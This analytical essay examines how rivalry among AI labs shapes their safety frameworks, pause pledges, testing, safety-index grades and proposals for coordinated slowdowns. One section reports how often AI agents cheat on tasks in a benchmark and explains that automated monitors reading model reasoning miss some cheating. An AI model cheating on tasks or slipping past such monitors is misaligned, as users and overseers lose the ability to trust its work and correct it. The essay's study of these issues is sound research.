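OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires the company to have safeguards before it releases a model that could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and also during development if the model could open new routes. In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause about competitors. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says that if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its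 own safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's.

Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause, which lets the least careful rival influence how careful OpenAI has to be. In Polborn's model, labs loosen their limits until they match that rival. OpenAI's conditions would stop it slightly before that point, and it has promised to announce any change, so outsiders should learn if it uses the clause. OpenAI (2026) said in May that the framework remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

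Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026. It had earlier committed to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* by the research organisation GovAI. The new version of its policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic no longer promises to meet the industry-wide standard alone.

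Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to a "collective action problem". If one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this has not happened yet but looks likely enough to prepare for.

An appendix lists the situations in which Anthropic makes commitments that depend on its competitors. The first two concern "highly capable" models, which either could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost or come with automated research dramatically accelerating AI progress.

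| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model | Delay as needed to contain catastrophic risk, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can contain the risk | Match or exceed those competitors' precautions, and delay until it can |
| Strong evidence that a competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

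The first commitment resembles Armstrong and colleagues' result for labs that know each other's capabilities, where the leader takes as much care as its lead allows. But in the race models, uncertainty about which of two labs was ahead often made them more careful, whereas under Anthropic's rule a leader that cannot prove its lead has no obligation to delay. Clear evidence of a lead would be hard to get when the top two companies are less than a point apart on the Epoch index and both may have unreleased models.

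The second commitment binds Anthropic to act if its competitors do the same. It requires evidence about every relevant competitor, so a single secretive or careless lab would release Anthropic from it. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether a situation applies. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it can also pause in other circumstances.

Google likewise writes in its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) that some safeguards would protect society effectively only if all relevant organisations provided similar protection. When Google decides whether the risk of misuse is acceptable, it may consider what other public models can do. It reasons that if those models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, its own release probably adds little risk. It may also accept security against theft that matches what others apply to similar models.

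This reasoning is sound for some dangers. A criminal who wants help with a cyberattack can choose the least protected of five equally capable models, and a thief can choose the least secure lab. Once one model has no safeguards, removing them from a second adds little risk. The risk of accidents, however, accumulates across labs. If each of five labs has an independent 2% chance of a serious accident, the chance of at least one is 9.6%, and the fifth lab accounts for 1.8 percentage points of it. Google's framework partly follows this distinction, since it does not use the comparison with other public models when it judges safeguards for models that automate AI research.

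### Why the promises weakened

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce the risks of AI, reports in its *AI Safety Index* (2026) that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally. Google DeepMind and Meta abandoned theirs entirely, according to *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike That Killed* (Krishan, 2026).

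The timing of both policy changes fits the prediction that close rivals take less care. The gap between the top two companies on the Epoch index narrowed in 2025, when OpenAI added its clause, and again in 2026, when Anthropic rewrote its policy. Semafor quotes an Anthropic executive who told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

But Anthropic had other reasons too. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) said that its tests often could not establish whether a model had passed a danger threshold, which made it hard to persuade other companies and governments to act. It also said that American politics had turned against regulation, and that no company could meet some of the highest standards alone, citing as an example a RAND report's assessment that security against the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible".

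A lab that promises to pause also has more to give up as the time to pause approaches. When Anthropic made its promise in 2023, language models were essentially chat programs. By February 2026, it was finding it increasingly hard to rule out that its models had reached the threshold for automating AI research. Similarly, a leading lab in the windfall model could regret an agreement that had seemed to require little sacrifice before anyone was ahead. Anthropic might therefore have rewritten its promise even without a close rival.

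Labs have copied stricter rules too. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its first one, and that some companies built filters like its own to guard against biological weapons. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists twelve companies with published policies. METR also notes that sixteen companies had promised such policies at a summit in Seoul in 2024, so imitation was not the only cause. This resembles the laboratory race in which players tended to copy their rival's last move, whether it was safe or unsafe.

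### Testing, reports and staff

The time a lab spends on testing before a release is the most direct sign of whether it is rushing. The Decoder noted reports in 2025 that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. OpenAI says in its framework that its models now improve more often, sometimes without a major training run, so it has built automated tests that can keep up and uses experts for slower investigations. The shorter reviews could therefore reflect better tools or lower standards, and review times alone don't show which.

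Some tests cannot be automated. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial to study biological risks, but the results remained ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended. A fast race can therefore make safety evidence out of date even if no lab cuts its testing budget.

The number of tests can also be a misleading measure of safety effort. In 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished one round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline. It then extended the interval to six months, halving the number of scheduled rounds, and said the shorter interval had led its teams to favour frequent tests over thorough ones.

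The Future of Life Institute found that Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek had no published safety framework, and it urged Mistral to publish a full one. xAI has a framework, but the reviewers found no procedure for using dangerous test results in release decisions. They also recommended that OpenAI assess the risks of using a model internally before, rather than after, its staff use it widely. If labs keep their strongest systems to themselves, a review conducted after internal use has spread comes too late for some of the most serious risks.

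Outsiders know least about the staff and computing power that labs devote to safety. The reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, and none of the index's 37 indicators measures the share of computing power a lab devotes to safety. The 5% in Gan's model is an assumption, and no comparable series shows whether the share falls when rivals catch up.

In April 2026, Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview, the clearest case of a leading lab giving up sales for safety. In June it released a successor with safeguards, Claude Fable 5, to the public. According to the Future of Life Institute, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend the new model within days, citing national security, and similar restrictions later applied to an OpenAI model.

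Anthropic held Mythos back while OpenAI led the public ranking, which is evidence against the simple prediction that close rivals always release as fast as they can. But restricting customers' access does not slow research on the next model, so Anthropic gave up revenue but not necessarily its position in the race.

### Do labs that are behind take less care?

For the *AI Safety Index*, seven experts graded nine companies using evidence gathered up to 3 June 2026. The scores use the American grade-point scale, from 0 for an F to 4.3 for an A+. The table compares them with the previous summer's scores, from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), and with Epoch AI's capability scores.

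| Company | Safety score, July 2025 | Safety score, July 2026 | Points behind the most capable model, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.66 | 0 |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.28 | 0.8 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.01 | Just over 5 |
| Meta | 1.06 | 1.32 | Under 15 |
| Z.ai | 0.62 | 0.88 | Under 15 |
| Alibaba Cloud | Not graded | 0.87 | Under 15 |
| xAI | 1.23 | 0.65 | Under 15 |
| DeepSeek | 0.37 | 0.47 | 7 |
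| Mistral | Not graded | 0.33 | 20 |

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have the best safety scores and are at or near the top on capability, while Mistral is last on both. This is what the contest models predict. DeepSeek fits less well, since it was only seven points behind the leader on capability but received an F for safety.

Several other explanations for the pattern are possible. The four highest-scoring companies are all American and keep their leading models closed. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, told Krishan that the top three might do well because they are American, or because they are the richest and have worked on safety longest. He declined to guess which. Companies with weaker models also have fewer dangerous abilities to test for.

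The index also rewards openness, so a company that works carefully but says little would score badly. The indicators include whether a company answered the institute's survey and whether it endorsed a public statement on superintelligence. The four companies that did not return the survey (Alibaba Cloud, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral) have the four lowest scores. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautions that the scores do not certify how safely a model performs in use.

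Following one company over time removes some of these differences. Meta closed most of its capability gap in early 2026 and rose from sixth place to fourth between the winter and summer editions of the index. This fits the idea that a lab takes more care once it has caught up. However, Meta and others were also publishing fuller frameworks because American and European legal deadlines were approaching. DeepSeek also caught up on capability but received failing grades in both summers.

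The index does not give a reliable trend for the industry either. Six of the seven companies graded in both summers improved as the race became closer, contrary to the first prediction. Since the December 2025 edition, however, four grades have fallen and only Meta's has risen. The institute added indicators on safety incidents and military use to the latest edition, which could have lowered some grades without any change in a company's safety work.

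Tests of the models themselves avoid the problem of rewarding paperwork. In early December 2026 the security start-up Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes how often AI agents cheat on tasks in 25 scenarios:

| Model | Company | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
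| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

xAI does badly here too, so its low grade on the index probably reflects more than poor disclosure. But Google's two models are nearly 55 percentage points apart, although the same company made both and faces the same rivals. Differences between models can evidently matter more than a company's position in the race. A more capable model may also cheat less because it can complete more tasks honestly, which would make weaker labs look careless even if they tried equally hard.

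Cheating is also difficult to count. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) measured cheating in its own evaluations with an automated monitor that reads a model's reasoning and actions. The monitor can miss cases, so the institute treats its rates as lower bounds. If two models each cheated in 4% of runs, but the monitor caught half of the first model's cheating and nearly all of the second's, the first would appear to cheat about half as often.

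### When competition makes labs more careful

Customers have reasons to pay for some kinds of safety. A company that uses an AI agent to write software does not want it to fake test results, so reliability is a selling point. A public table of cheating rates makes it easier to compare models' reliability and could lead labs to compete on it.

Armstrong and colleagues leave out the commercial benefit of safety. In the earlier example with enmity of 0.5, complete safety lowered a team's score by a full point, and a leader 0.3 ahead could sustain a safety level of only 0.6. Suppose instead that customers value reliability enough to restore 0.4 points. Complete safety then lowers the score by 0.6 points, and the leader can sustain it, since 0.3/(0.6 × 0.5) = 1.

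Customers reward only the safety they notice and want. A filter that stops someone from designing a weapon protects people who may never use the model, and it sometimes annoys customers. Competition for customers could therefore make agents more honest while weakening safeguards for everyone else, much as garages competing for customers passed cars that should have failed emissions tests. A low cheating rate among agents is better evidence of the safety customers want than of safeguards that protect other people.

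Safety effort also depends on cost. Anthropic says it put its current safeguards against chemical and biological weapons in place alone and at reasonable cost, but may not be able to do the same at higher levels of capability. The third commitment in its appendix covers better safeguards that it could copy at similar or lower cost. Such improvements can spread by imitation much more easily than a long delay, which helps the delaying lab's rivals.

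### Steps toward joint restraint

The Future of Life Institute reports that Hassabis and Amodei discussed a conditional pause at Davos in January 2026 and that Anthropic and OpenAI later endorsed, within days of each other, the option of slowing or pausing. Each proposal depended on several well-funded companies, in countries including the United States and China, stopping at the same time on terms that others could verify. The proposals did not define what would start or end a pause, or who would decide.

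These statements match the prediction that labs would slow down together, but they are weak evidence for it. Even a lab with no wish to slow down could promise to stop if everybody else does, as long as nobody expects that to happen. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the outcome depends on how soon a firm can see that its rival has stopped. Work on verification is therefore better evidence than another statement of support.

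In the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, published on 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 people at AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They did not ask for an immediate stop.

Some labs have given outside evaluators access. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff access similar to its own employees', and compared them to bank examiners working inside a bank. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with the outside assessors METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The assessors publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

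METR now works with both companies, which could help each trust claims about the other. But these arrangements are voluntary, and if a report is delayed, a rival learns later that something has changed. The companies also chose the evaluators, so an evaluator has some of the same reasons to be lenient as a garage that tests its own customers' cars.

Amodei called for a slowdown in September, with support from Hassabis, Altman and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns xAI. In November, Amodei proposed laws in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside labs. The laws would also let the government block risky training and make labs wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

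A lab might support the proposed 60-day wait as a rule for all labs even if it would not adopt the wait alone. The top model on the Epoch index usually loses its place in about 49 days, so a lab that waited 60 days by itself could easily fall behind. If every lab waited equally long after its own advance, the rule would delay them all without causing any of them to lose ground to the others.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026, goes less far. According to Reuters, the White House said on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors.

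The Accord could have the most effect at SpaceX, because reviewers found no meaningful safety team at xAI. It may have little effect at companies that already have safety teams and outside evaluators. It sets no common limit on speed, so it does not slow the race in Gan's model. It also does not bind Chinese or European developers. Both deadlines are still ahead in early December, so the companies' compliance is unknown.

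### Who gains from slowing down

A call for restraint may also serve a lab's own interests. A freeze on development would preserve the leader's advantage. In the simulation by Zhang and colleagues, a cartel that cared only about profit released models less often than competing companies did. Safety rules can also keep newcomers out. In the free-entry model, a prize of 100 and an entry cost of 4 leave room for five labs. If testing and audits added 5 to each lab's fixed cost, that number would fall to three. Axios reported that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture".

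The *Responsible Scaling Policy* proposes sparing smaller developers unnecessary compliance costs, which would reduce this effect. A plan can benefit the companies that propose it and still make the race safer, particularly if fewer labs mean fewer places where an accident can happen. Anthropic's model led the Epoch index when Amodei rejected a general pause, which is hard to explain if he wanted to freeze the ranking. Musk supported a slowdown although xAI was behind, which does not fit the idea that only leaders want one, but a slowdown that held back the leaders more would give xAI time to catch up.
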